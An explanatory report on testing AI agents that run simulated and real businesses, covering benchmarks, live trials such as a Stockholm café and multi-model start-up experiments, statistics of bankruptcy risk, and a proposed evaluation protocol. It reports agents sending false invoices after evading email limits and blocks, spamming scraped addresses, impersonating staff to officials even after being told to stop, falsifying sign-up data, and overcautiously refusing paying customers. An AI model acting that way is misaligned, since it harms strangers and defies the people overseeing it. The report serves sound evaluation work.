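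Even so, a single capability score can't predict every result, because the simulations rank models differently. Eleven models appear in both CEO-BENCH and E-Commerce Bench, and the rank correlation between their results is just under 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Among these 11, GPT-5.5 ranks third in E-Commerce Bench but ninth in CEO-BENCH, while Qwen3.7-Max ranks tenth in E-Commerce Bench and fourth in CEO-BENCH.

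Part of this disagreement is probably due to chance. With three to five runs per model, one bankruptcy can move a model several places in the ranking, and this noise lowers the measured correlation even if the underlying link is strong. CEO-BENCH also ranks models by their best run, which favours those with erratic results. More runs might show that capability predicts earnings better than it seems to now.

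But the same model can earn very different amounts depending on its harness and reasoning effort. Qwen3.7-Max came sixth of eight in *MerchantBench* with ReAct and first with Hermes. GLM-5.2 averaged 301,000 yuan in E-Commerce Bench at high reasoning effort but only 115,000 at maximum effort. A more elaborate harness doesn't always help. Hermes raised earnings for seven of the eight models in *MerchantBench*, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in CEO-BENCH when they ran in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own coding tools. They also took far fewer steps per simulated day in those tools. A business owner can't tell from a score on separate coding tasks, even an accurate one, which harness will keep an agent working for a year.

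Model rankings on other benchmarks made up of separate tasks sometimes match those in simulated businesses and sometimes don't. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional workflows, Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 38.2%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5.5 earned the least of these four in Vending-Bench 2. On GAIA2, an assistant benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on both sets of tasks, by 6 and 13 percentage points. Opus 4.6 also earned more on average in E-Commerce Bench (258,000 yuan against 190,000), but it went bankrupt in two of its five runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none.

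## Agents running real businesses

In a simulated company, the designers decide how customers react, how much a fraud costs and whether anyone complains. Since 2025, several operators have put agents in charge of real shops and start-ups, where other people decide these things, and most of the businesses lost money.

### Anthropic's office shop

In early 2025, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set up this trial, Project Vend, with Andon Labs to test whether results from a simulated vending machine carry over to a physical one.

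The agent, Claudius, could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging system. VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* (2025) reports that Claudius emailed people when the machine needed restocking. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, it had to make a profit by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

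The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes, according to The Decoder. Particle News adds that the agent sold them at a loss, priced other goods wrongly and made up an account on the payment service Venmo. On 1 April the agent insisted it could deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent security many panicked messages. In the first Vending-Bench, a formula turned prices into sales, so no customer could talk the agent into a bad deal the way the office staff did in the real shop.

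In the second phase, Anthropic introduced newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5), a customer database, a view of the inventory, a "CEO" agent and another agent that designed merchandise, according to AllMind AI's *Project Vend*, a summary of the company's report. Anthropic also added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026). The Decoder attributes the improvement to better software and more bureaucracy, but notes that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still made legal errors. Anthropic sees a wide gap between "capable" and "completely robust".

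Because the model, the tools, the procedures and the number of machines all changed, we can't tell how much each contributed. Anthropic also kept adjusting the system during both phases and reports profits for all locations combined. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that people probably couldn't run the office machine much better. That is the operator's opinion, and no published trial has had a person run the same machine.

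### A café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, each with an agent as manager. The café's agent, Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, hired staff, ordered goods and sent instructions over Slack. Human baristas made the coffee and served customers.

Mona ordered far too much. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes both examples from Andon Labs. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

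According to Futurism, Andon Labs says the agent forgot purchases once they dropped out of its context window. The napkins were still in the café after the agent had lost the record of ordering them. A benchmark that resets the environment and the conversation together can't show this mismatch across tasks. An inventory view like the one in Project Vend should help, because the agent could check its stock instead of having to remember what it bought.

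AP (2026) reported that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its starting budget. Futurism puts that budget at $21,000. Some of the money presumably paid for equipment and stock that the café still had, so the loss was probably smaller than the fall in cash.

The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the agent's model fees matched or exceeded the revenue. With so few customers, even perfect ordering probably wouldn't make the café profitable.

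The agent also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. PYMNTS reports that it did so again, under a different name, after someone told it to stop. A café that needs a licence depends on the officials' trust, but its bank balance would not show the impersonation.

In August, Luna, the agent at the San Francisco shop, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the relevant policy but had forgotten it and needed a reminder (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). This failure differs from those in the memory experiments, where agents did harm by holding on to false rules. By September the shop was losing money, although its staff were content (Schäfer, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*).

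### Seven start-ups in 72 hours

The agents in these shops had premises and staff. Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents with real money, gave its agents only a computer, some cash and a one-line instruction. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the company's 24-hour trial with an existing iPhone app. The agent started with $350 and 61 users and finished with $250.50, 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, which presumably includes model fees.

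In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and told them to "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Each had a Mac mini, a bank account, an email address and an account with Stripe, a payment service. The trial was meant to last 72 hours. The agents earned nothing, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

Some of the agents did serious harm along the way. Qwen 3.8 offered to audit public code for a fee, and its run went as follows:

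1. It audited several projects for free and emailed the results to their owners.
2. It reached its email provider's sending limit.
3. It subscribed to another email service and sent 113 more messages, until that service temporarily blocked the account.
4. It noticed that Stripe emails its invoices itself, so the sending limits would not apply.
5. It sent strangers 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, for work they had not ordered and it had not done. They came to $12,350.

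The agent had considered whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". When recipients complained, Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled every invoice. Grok 4.5 used the same trick to send another $81 in invoices.

The sending quota was a resource that ran out, and the block was feedback, but both agents treated the quota and the block as technical obstacles. A test that ended at the first block would have recorded some unwanted email but no invoices.

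Grok 4.5 also collected about 780 email addresses from threads on Hacker News, a technology forum, where people were looking for work. It offered them a paid service for rewriting their CVs. Some replied "STOP", and one complained publicly of getting about three emails a day.

Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and the one running on Muse slept for over 40 hours in a row. The seven businesses had only 11 genuine visitors between them, so the agents had little to wait for unless they found more visitors. Sleeping can be sensible when an agent is waiting for something, as the agents in *SentinelBench* were.

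The small number of visitors also makes the lack of revenue hard to interpret. If 4% of visitors to a decent website buy something, there is a 64% chance that none of 11 visitors will buy anything (0.96¹¹ ≈ 0.64). The trial shows that the agents failed to attract customers, but it hardly tests whether anyone wanted their products.

The agents spent about $360 of their money, while Bottleneck Labs paid around $2,800 in model fees. That is $400 per agent, more than the $300 each started with. If the agents had paid their own fees, the average business would have gone bankrupt within three days.

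### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the fullest description of the set-up, reports that each business had a bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and that its agent could start other agents to help.

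The rules addressed some of the problems Bottleneck Labs had run into. They banned unsolicited messages, required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and excluded anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. Faisal says they also banned human help, but reports that GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for it and that some agents passed tasks to a human, so people may have done some of the work.

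| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

None of the 15 businesses made a profit, and the model that ranked first made no sales. Together, the businesses lost $2,742, not counting model fees, which Andon Labs did not publish.

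GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also applied the 24-hour rule too strictly and turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

Claude Fable 5.2's businesses included selling energy-code reports to builders and printing funeral programmes. The funeral business had the highest revenue of all 15 businesses, $338 from two sales, but also the largest loss. It must have spent about $840 of its $1,000.

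All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for human-run businesses. Its 11 sales therefore took roughly 650 clicks. Its revenue and losses imply total spending of $1,711, or about $2.64 per click, while each click brought in $1.08. At a 4% rate, each click would have brought in $2.54, so the five businesses would have almost broken even if the extra sales had cost nothing to deliver. But the 4% may come from established shops, and a three-day-old website has no reviews or returning customers.

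The ranking of the top two models is uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra's average loss was $113 smaller than Fable 5.2's, but because each model ran only five businesses, the standard error of that difference is about $88. The funeral business accounts for half of Fable 5.2's losses.

The ranking also doesn't measure conduct. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have, while Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date.

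### Why a short profit score rewards doing nothing

A short test counts most of a new business's start-up costs and little of what they earn later, as the first month of the best run in CEO-BENCH showed. Compare three agents:

| Agent | Profit after 3 days | Profit after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $300 at the start, then earns $10 a day | −$270 | $3,350 |
| Does nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Spends nothing at the start, then loses $5 a day | −$15 | −$1,825 |

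Ranked by profit after three days, doing nothing comes first, a business that will lose money every day of the year comes second, and the only business worth owning comes last. That business needs 30 days to earn back its $300, so any profit score taken before then ranks it below an agent that does nothing.

In MMM-Bench, an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses. Andon Labs commented that GPT-6.2 Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", although it still spent some money. Similarly, in Bottleneck Labs' trial, an agent that slept for all 72 hours would have kept its $300, while the seven agents that took part lost an average of $51 each.

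The reason GPT-6.2 Astra held back is less clear. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark, adds that the agent reached its conclusion more from pessimism than from data. A three-day test gives the same score to an agent that holds back because it has only 77 hours and one that holds back out of pessimism. Over a year, the first might invest, while the second might stay idle and run the business badly.

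### How far single cases can be trusted

One case is enough to show that a failure can happen. Qwen 3.8's invoices and Mona's emails to the licensing department show that some agents deceive or pressure real people. An unrealistic simulator can't explain these cases, and the job seekers who got Grok's emails had never agreed to take part in an experiment. Claude Opus 5 lied to simulated suppliers, but it might behave differently in a live business. The live cases involve different models and situations, so they don't settle that question.

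The cases are much weaker evidence of how often agents fail. If each new business had an 18% chance of making a profit within 77 hours, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 15 did. *Make Me a Million-Bench* also ran in the weeks before Christmas, which may have helped a business selling Santa videos and hurt one selling building reports. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists poor reproducibility among the limits of such deployments, and nobody can restart the café with the same customers to test a different model.

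None of these trials had a human comparison group. New businesses often lose money in their first days, and someone with $1,000 and 77 hours might well have done no better than Fable 5.2. Andon Labs concludes that the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The results support the first claim only for very young businesses. To show that the models are getting close, Andon Labs would need to compare them with earlier models or with people on the same task.

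Most of the figures also come from the companies that ran the trials, and these companies benefit from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond marketing. Andon Labs describes its café as a controlled setting for finding failures and formally employs everyone who works there. Bottleneck Labs published the full logs of its 72-hour trial, so others can at least check its account.

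The losses are also weak evidence about persistence. Simulated vending machines and machines in busy offices come with customers, but most of the new businesses had to find their own. A benchmark that resets after every attempt could test whether an agent can write an advertisement that turns clicks into sales. The café's repeated orders are better evidence that resets hide failures, because each order could look reasonable to someone who didn't know what was already in the storeroom.

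## What a test of long-run economic consequences would need

A test could catch the Stockholm café's repeated orders only if the 6,000 napkins were still in the storeroom when the agent placed its next order. It would also need enough runs to distinguish poor management from bad luck, and a way to trace a loss to the decision that caused it. Existing simulations do parts of this.

### An environment that keeps the consequences

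The simulator should keep its own record of cash, stock, debts and customers, separate from the agent's notes. The evaluator can then compare the two and see when the notes became inaccurate.

Budgets have to be able to run out, including the one for the agent's own computing. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state when an agent can pay its own way. Its expected revenue over a period must at least equal its costs:

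E[R] ≥ C(model use) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transaction fees) + C(retries).

An agent can meet this condition and still go bankrupt if its bills come due before its revenue arrives. The simulator should therefore deduct computing costs from the agent's cash as they arise.

How much computing costs matter depends on the size of the business. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial, computing cost more than the agents' starting money. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents run 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol ended with an average of 309,350 yuan and used about $240 of computing per run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ended with 133,920 yuan and used about $3.

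*AutoVend* also reports growth in assets per dollar of computing, and DeepSeek scores by far the highest on that measure. But an owner with one set of machines would rather have GPT-6.1 Sol, whose extra 175,000 yuan (about $25,000) is far more than its computing bill. Subtracting the bill from profit is therefore better than dividing profit by it. Evaluators should also publish how many tokens the agent read and wrote, so that others can redo the calculation when prices change. Counting only the tokens written isn't enough, because the agents that Froger and colleagues ran without resets wrote less per task but had longer histories to read.

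The test must give the agent a fair chance to discover and repair delayed effects, or it will measure luck. In SMB Bench, Bansal and colleagues kept a delayed effect only if ignoring it cost at least 0.25% of normal revenue in four or more of the six businesses, and only if the buyer had a workable remedy.

Conditions should also change without notice. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, built 18 simulated applications in which conditions change this way one to three times during a series of 16 to 32 tasks. For example, a delivery directory may move while the delivery policy stays the same. The agent then has to correct the location in its notes without losing the policy. Its budget is large enough to check what has changed, but too small to search everything again.

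Unlike a real business, which has no natural end point, every simulation has to stop. If the agent knows the end date, it can profit from running the business down, as in CEO-BENCH. An evaluator can instead draw the end date at random and keep it hidden. For example, if a run has a 1% chance of ending on each day after day 300, the agent can always expect about 100 more days and never knows that it is in the last month.

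The score should also reflect the condition in which the agent leaves the business. SMB Bench writes off stock that won't sell before it spoils. If short deliveries have driven customers away, it also deducts a charge based on the next 28 days of lost orders. A more general method would let a simple rule run the business for another 90 days before measuring its cash, so that unpaid bills, refund claims and lost customers affect the result.

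### What to compare the agent with

| Baseline | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Whether trading was worthwhile at all | Looks too good in short tests |
| A simple rule | Whether the agent adds anything to routine management | Its designer may have tuned it to the simulator |
| Skilled people | What is achievable with the same information | Slow and expensive, so there are few runs |
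| An optimal policy | How much room for improvement is left | Hard to calculate for a whole business |

Doing nothing costs almost nothing to include, and it would have beaten all 15 businesses in MMM-Bench.

The simple rule in *AutoVend* estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks weekly and adjusts prices through small trials. It uses only information that the agents can see. It ended with 210,970 yuan, which was more money than four of the five models had, and its result varied by only about 1% across random seeds.

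Evaluators can turn human expertise into a written strategy and run it hundreds of times. SMB Bench, for example, has a scripted expert based on wholesalers' practices. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human-designed strategies for a cross-border shop and found that even the best model fell far behind. A written strategy can't improvise when something unexpected happens, so it is still worth having a few people run the business themselves.

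Optimal policies are easiest to find for small problems. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) generates purchasing, scheduling and pricing tasks that each have a known best action. In some pricing tasks, demand drifts, so the best price changes over 100 periods. For a whole business, the reference policy often has to use information that the agent lacks. SMB Bench's solver uses information about the future and earns $16,923 per quarter, while the scripted expert earns $10,795.

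Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, avoid this problem in a 26-week simulation of restocking. Their reference policy sees exactly what the agent sees and uses it to update the probabilities of hidden causes, such as a failing supplier. They place each agent on a scale from a simple rule (0) to this reference (1):

skill = (agent − rule) / (reference − rule).

The skill score from this formula depends heavily on the reference. On SMB Bench, where the simple rule earns $6,412, GPT-6 Astra's average of $7,749 gives a skill of 0.31 against the scripted expert but 0.13 against the solver.

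### Why the average misleads

Suppose two agents each run a shop for a year, ten times:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Final balances | Five of $5,000, five of $7,000 | Seven of $12,000, three of $0 |
| Mean | $6,000 | $8,400 |
| Median | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Bankruptcies | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Mean of the three worst runs | $5,000 | $0 |

Agent B has the higher mean and an even higher median. An investor with a thousand small shops might sensibly choose it. But with a 70% chance of survival each year, someone with a single shop would have only a 34% chance of still owning it after three years (0.7³).

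A long-run test should therefore report several measures besides the average:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Probability of ruin | Share of runs that reach a state from which they can't continue, such as having no cash and no credit |
| Survival over time | Share of runs still in business on each day |
| Spread and worst cases | Standard deviation, and the average of the worst tenth of runs |
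| Time to drop a false rule | Days from when the records contradict the rule until the agent stops acting on it for good |
| Recovery | Days after a planted error until the business is worth within, say, 5% of an identical copy without the error |
| Unmet obligations | Value of undelivered orders, unpaid bills and refunds owed |
| Losses imposed on others | What customers and suppliers lose through the agent's lies, false invoices or broken promises |

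Survival is harder to calculate when some runs stop early for unrelated reasons, such as a server failure. Suppose two of ten runs go bankrupt on day 60, a server failure stops one on day 100, and another goes bankrupt on day 200. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the survival rates among the runs still going at each bankruptcy:

S = (8/10) × (6/7) ≈ 69%.

This works only if the interruptions are unrelated to the state of the business, which would not be true if an agent refused to continue because its shop was failing. Resuming interrupted runs is better where possible. Bansal and colleagues resumed 20 runs from the last completed morning and lost only five of 864.

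For false rules, the evaluator should record both when the agent writes down the right explanation and when it acts on it. In one SMB Bench run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on weak outside demand on day 33 and didn't protect its customers from short deliveries until day 71. But acting quickly doesn't guarantee a good result. In *STOCKTAKE*, the two models that did worse than the simple rule ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had identified the problem. They seem to have spent more on protection than it was worth.

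Huang and colleagues check the agent's notes after every task. One of their measures is the share of changed facts that the notes get right after the first affected task. Another depends on how soon the notes contain all the new facts as well as the old ones that are still true. If this first happens after task τ of the L tasks in the period, the score is

100 × (L − τ + 1) / L.

An agent that reaches that point after the fourth of ten tasks scores 70. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 64.6 on this measure, but it had recorded only 24.7% of the changes after the first affected task. No model had recorded more than 38% by then.

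Neither measure shows whether a correction lasts. In *AutoVend*, GLM-5.3-Flash tried on day 163 to send four units of a product to each of four machines, although the warehouse had only three units in total. It fixed the mistake that day but made the same four requests again on day 168. For instance, an evaluator could count a rule as dropped only if the agent doesn't go back to it within 30 days.

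A test would need to record losses imposed on others separately, because they can count as the agent's income. If strangers had paid Qwen 3.8's false invoices, it would have ranked first by profit.

### How little a few runs can show

If an agent's true bankruptcy rate is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent runs without a bankruptcy is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with no bankruptcies, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

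p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a bankruptcy | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Andon Labs bases most of its Vending-Bench 2 scores on five runs per model, and both *AutoVend* and *MerchantBench* use three. These samples can reveal large differences in average profit, but they can't show that an agent is safe from bankruptcy. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) likewise argues that a single success proves something is possible but gives little evidence about rare disasters. The limits in the table also apply only to businesses like the ones tested. All of the agents' runs in *AutoVend* took place in one simulated world, so more runs there wouldn't show how the agents would do in another.

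Comparing two agents takes even more runs. Agent B's three bankruptcies against none for agent A could be due to chance. If both agents had the same true risk and three of the 20 runs failed, all three failures would be agent B's about 11% of the time. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% and a 20% risk of bankruptcy needs roughly 200 runs per agent.

Average profits can be just as uncertain. With 12 quarters per model, Bansal and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about $2,300 or more between their trained and untrained models. They would have needed about 28 quarters per model for the observed gain of $1,489 to reach two standard errors.

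Long runs make such samples expensive. A Vending-Bench 2 run costs $104 in fees for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra, so 59 runs would cost about $6,100 and $48,000 respectively. The Astra total is more than the cost of all 21,730 short runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

Saved states can stretch the budget. Suppose 12 of 60 runs fall below a quarter of their starting cash. The evaluator restores each of them at that moment and continues it five times with new random events. If 18 of these 60 continuations end in bankruptcy, the estimated risk is

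(12/60) × (18/60) = 6%.

Statisticians call this technique splitting. It concentrates the runs where bankruptcy is likely. But continuations from the same state resemble one another, so the estimate is less certain than it would be with 60 unrelated starting points.

### How to find the cause of a failure

Comparing runs with and without a reset shows whether persistence matters, as in *No Reset*. To see how it matters, the evaluator can reset the agent's memory and the world separately:

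| | World carries over | World restored |
|---|---|---|
| Memory carries over | Ordinary business | Earlier work can help or harm only through memory |
| Memory cleared | Earlier work can help or harm only through the world | Ordinary benchmark |

Huang and colleagues ran both versions in the left-hand column. GPT-6.1 Sol's average task score was 74.0 when it kept its notes and earlier history and 24.8 when the evaluator cleared them. The tight search budget partly explains the size of this gap, because agents without notes couldn't rediscover everything within it.

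If an evaluator resets the environment but keeps the agent's memory, notes that were true can become false. For example, if the evaluator emptied the café's storeroom overnight, the agent's notes would list napkins that no longer existed. In the coding tasks of *No Reset*, Froger and colleagues therefore told the agent each time they restored the official code. They also treated each sequence of tasks as one unit when calculating margins of error, because tasks in a sequence share a history. Their 420 coding tasks formed only 11 sequences, so they had far fewer independent observations than tasks.

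Resets can hide benefits as well as harm. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 difficult tasks. It scored 43.0 on average when it worked continuously, and 36.1 when it made six two-hour attempts, starting fresh each time, and only the best counted. Accumulated experience probably helped, but some of the work may take more than two hours.

To find out whether a particular decision caused a loss, the evaluator can restore the morning of the decision, change only that decision, and run both versions to the end, as in the SMB Bench replays. Both versions should face the same later weather, customers and late deliveries. If final profits vary with a standard deviation of $8,000, the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation of about $11,300. If sharing those events gives the two results a correlation of 0.9, that figure falls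 to about $3,600, and the evaluator needs only a tenth as many pairs for the same precision. The agent's own choices also vary, so each version still needs several continuations.

The same method can isolate the effect of resource depletion. The evaluator makes two copies of a struggling business, gives one an extra $1,000 in cash, and subtracts that amount from its final balance. If the copy with the extra cash usually recovers and the other usually fails, the shortage of cash caused the difference. Few experiments so far have separated this effect from the agent's other problems.

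To test the effect of false rules, the evaluator can edit one entry in the agent's notes, as researchers did with the agents on the simulated island. One copy of the agent gets a false statement about a supplier, and another gets an irrelevant statement of the same length. The evaluator can then measure how long the false rule lasts, how much it costs the agent, and whether the agent derives it again after the evaluator deletes it.

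### Three trade-offs

Realistic suppliers make runs harder to repeat. As a compromise, fixed code in E-Commerce Bench decides every price, concession and refusal, and a language model only puts the decision into words. This removes one source of noise, but the agent's own choices still vary from run to run, so Fan and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that it eliminates noise from the evaluation. An evaluator could measure profit with fixed suppliers and look for unforeseen misconduct with a smaller number that respond freely.

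Live trials can then reveal problems that the simulator's designers didn't think of. They are much worse than simulators for testing recovery, because nobody can undo a planted error that harms a real customer. Zhu and Cai note that researchers often test recovery only in environments they can reset.

For a fixed amount of simulated time, longer runs mean fewer runs. Thirty simulated years can be split into 30 one-year runs or 120 three-month runs. If none of the short runs ends in bankruptcy, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is about 2.5% per quarter. Over four quarters, that comes to 9.5%, the same limit as from 30 one-year runs without a bankruptcy. So if the risk is the same in every quarter, short runs are just as informative, and they finish sooner because more of them can run in parallel. Long runs are still useful because the risk may change as debts, bad notes and lost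 customers accumulate. A mixed design can run some simulations for a full year to reach realistic late states, then start many shorter runs from those states.

Money is easy to count, but judging agents only by money encourages cheating. Performance targets are a common cause of accounting fraud in human companies. *CoffeeBench* (2026), which simulates a coffee supply chain of six companies run by agents, therefore also tests whether agents under pressure to meet targets inflate their figures. For example, two companies could sell the same beans back and forth to raise their recorded sales. The evaluator should calculate results from the simulator's own records and exclude such trades.

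An agent can also profit from a flaw in the simulator without deceiving anyone. Pan and colleagues changed some of their marketplace's mechanisms to check that high profits came from business skill, not from neglect or shortcuts that work only in the simulator.

Fines don't fully prevent misconduct, because an agent may decide that a lie is worth the fine. A stricter test would fail any run that seriously harms outsiders, whatever its profit. But agents can also be too cautious, as GPT-6.2 Astra was when it turned away paying customers. In *MerchantBench*, Shi and colleagues report profit alongside fines, the shop's rating and the share of problem orders, so readers can weigh them.

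### Short tests as a first screen

It makes sense to check that an agent can read an invoice before spending $810 on a simulated year. Short tests are cheap, they show which skill an agent lacks, and their scores are partly related to earnings in long simulations.

Early results can also predict later ones. In *EdgeBench*, a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted each model's average score over the rest of a 12-hour run to within about one point. However, that score averages the best result so far on each of 134 tasks, so it can never fall. A business can lose everything it has gained, and a forecast of this kind of average would not predict that loss.

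Short tests are better for rejecting agents than for approving them. In SMB Bench, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 looked similar until the delayed effects of their mistakes appeared. Short tests should also measure skills rather than early profit, because sensible investments look bad when judged by early profit.

### One feasible protocol

An evaluation of an agent that is meant to run a shop could go as follows:

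1. Test the agent on 200 short tasks from the business, such as checking a delivery or answering a complaint, with a reset after each. Continue only if it does routine work reliably.
2. Generate 60 simulated shops with different products, suppliers and unannounced changes, and keep them secret. Publish the harness, the definition of ruin and the main measures before the first run.
3. Run three baselines on all 60 shops: doing nothing, a simple rule tuned on other shops, and a strategy written by experienced shopkeepers. Have five shopkeepers run one shop each in person.
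4. Let the agent run every shop once for about a year, with a hidden end date. Deduct its computing bill from its cash every day, and save the complete state every morning.
5. Hand each surviving shop to the simple rule for 90 days, then count the money, the unmet obligations and the losses to others.
6. Pick 20 saved mornings at random and make five copies of each. Add an irrelevant note to the first, clear the second agent's notes, add a false note to the third, place a mistaken bulk order in the fourth, and add cash to the fifth. Run each copy twice for 60 days with matching random events.
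7. Report the full set of measures with margins of error, and release the logs.

The main runs cover 60 simulated years, and the copies add about 33 more. At the Vending-Bench 2 fees, together they would cost about $9,700 for GPT-6 Sol and $75,000 for GPT-6 Astra, plus the shopkeepers' wages. If no shop went bankrupt in the 60 main runs, the true bankruptcy rate for shops of this kind would probably be below 5%.

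With only 20 shops, the costs would fall to about $5,500 and $43,000, but the limit on the bankruptcy rate would rise to 14%. The copies show which failures come from the agent's notes, its earlier mistakes or a lack of cash, so a team that wants to improve the agent should keep them. A team that mainly wants to know whether the agent is safe to use should cut them first.
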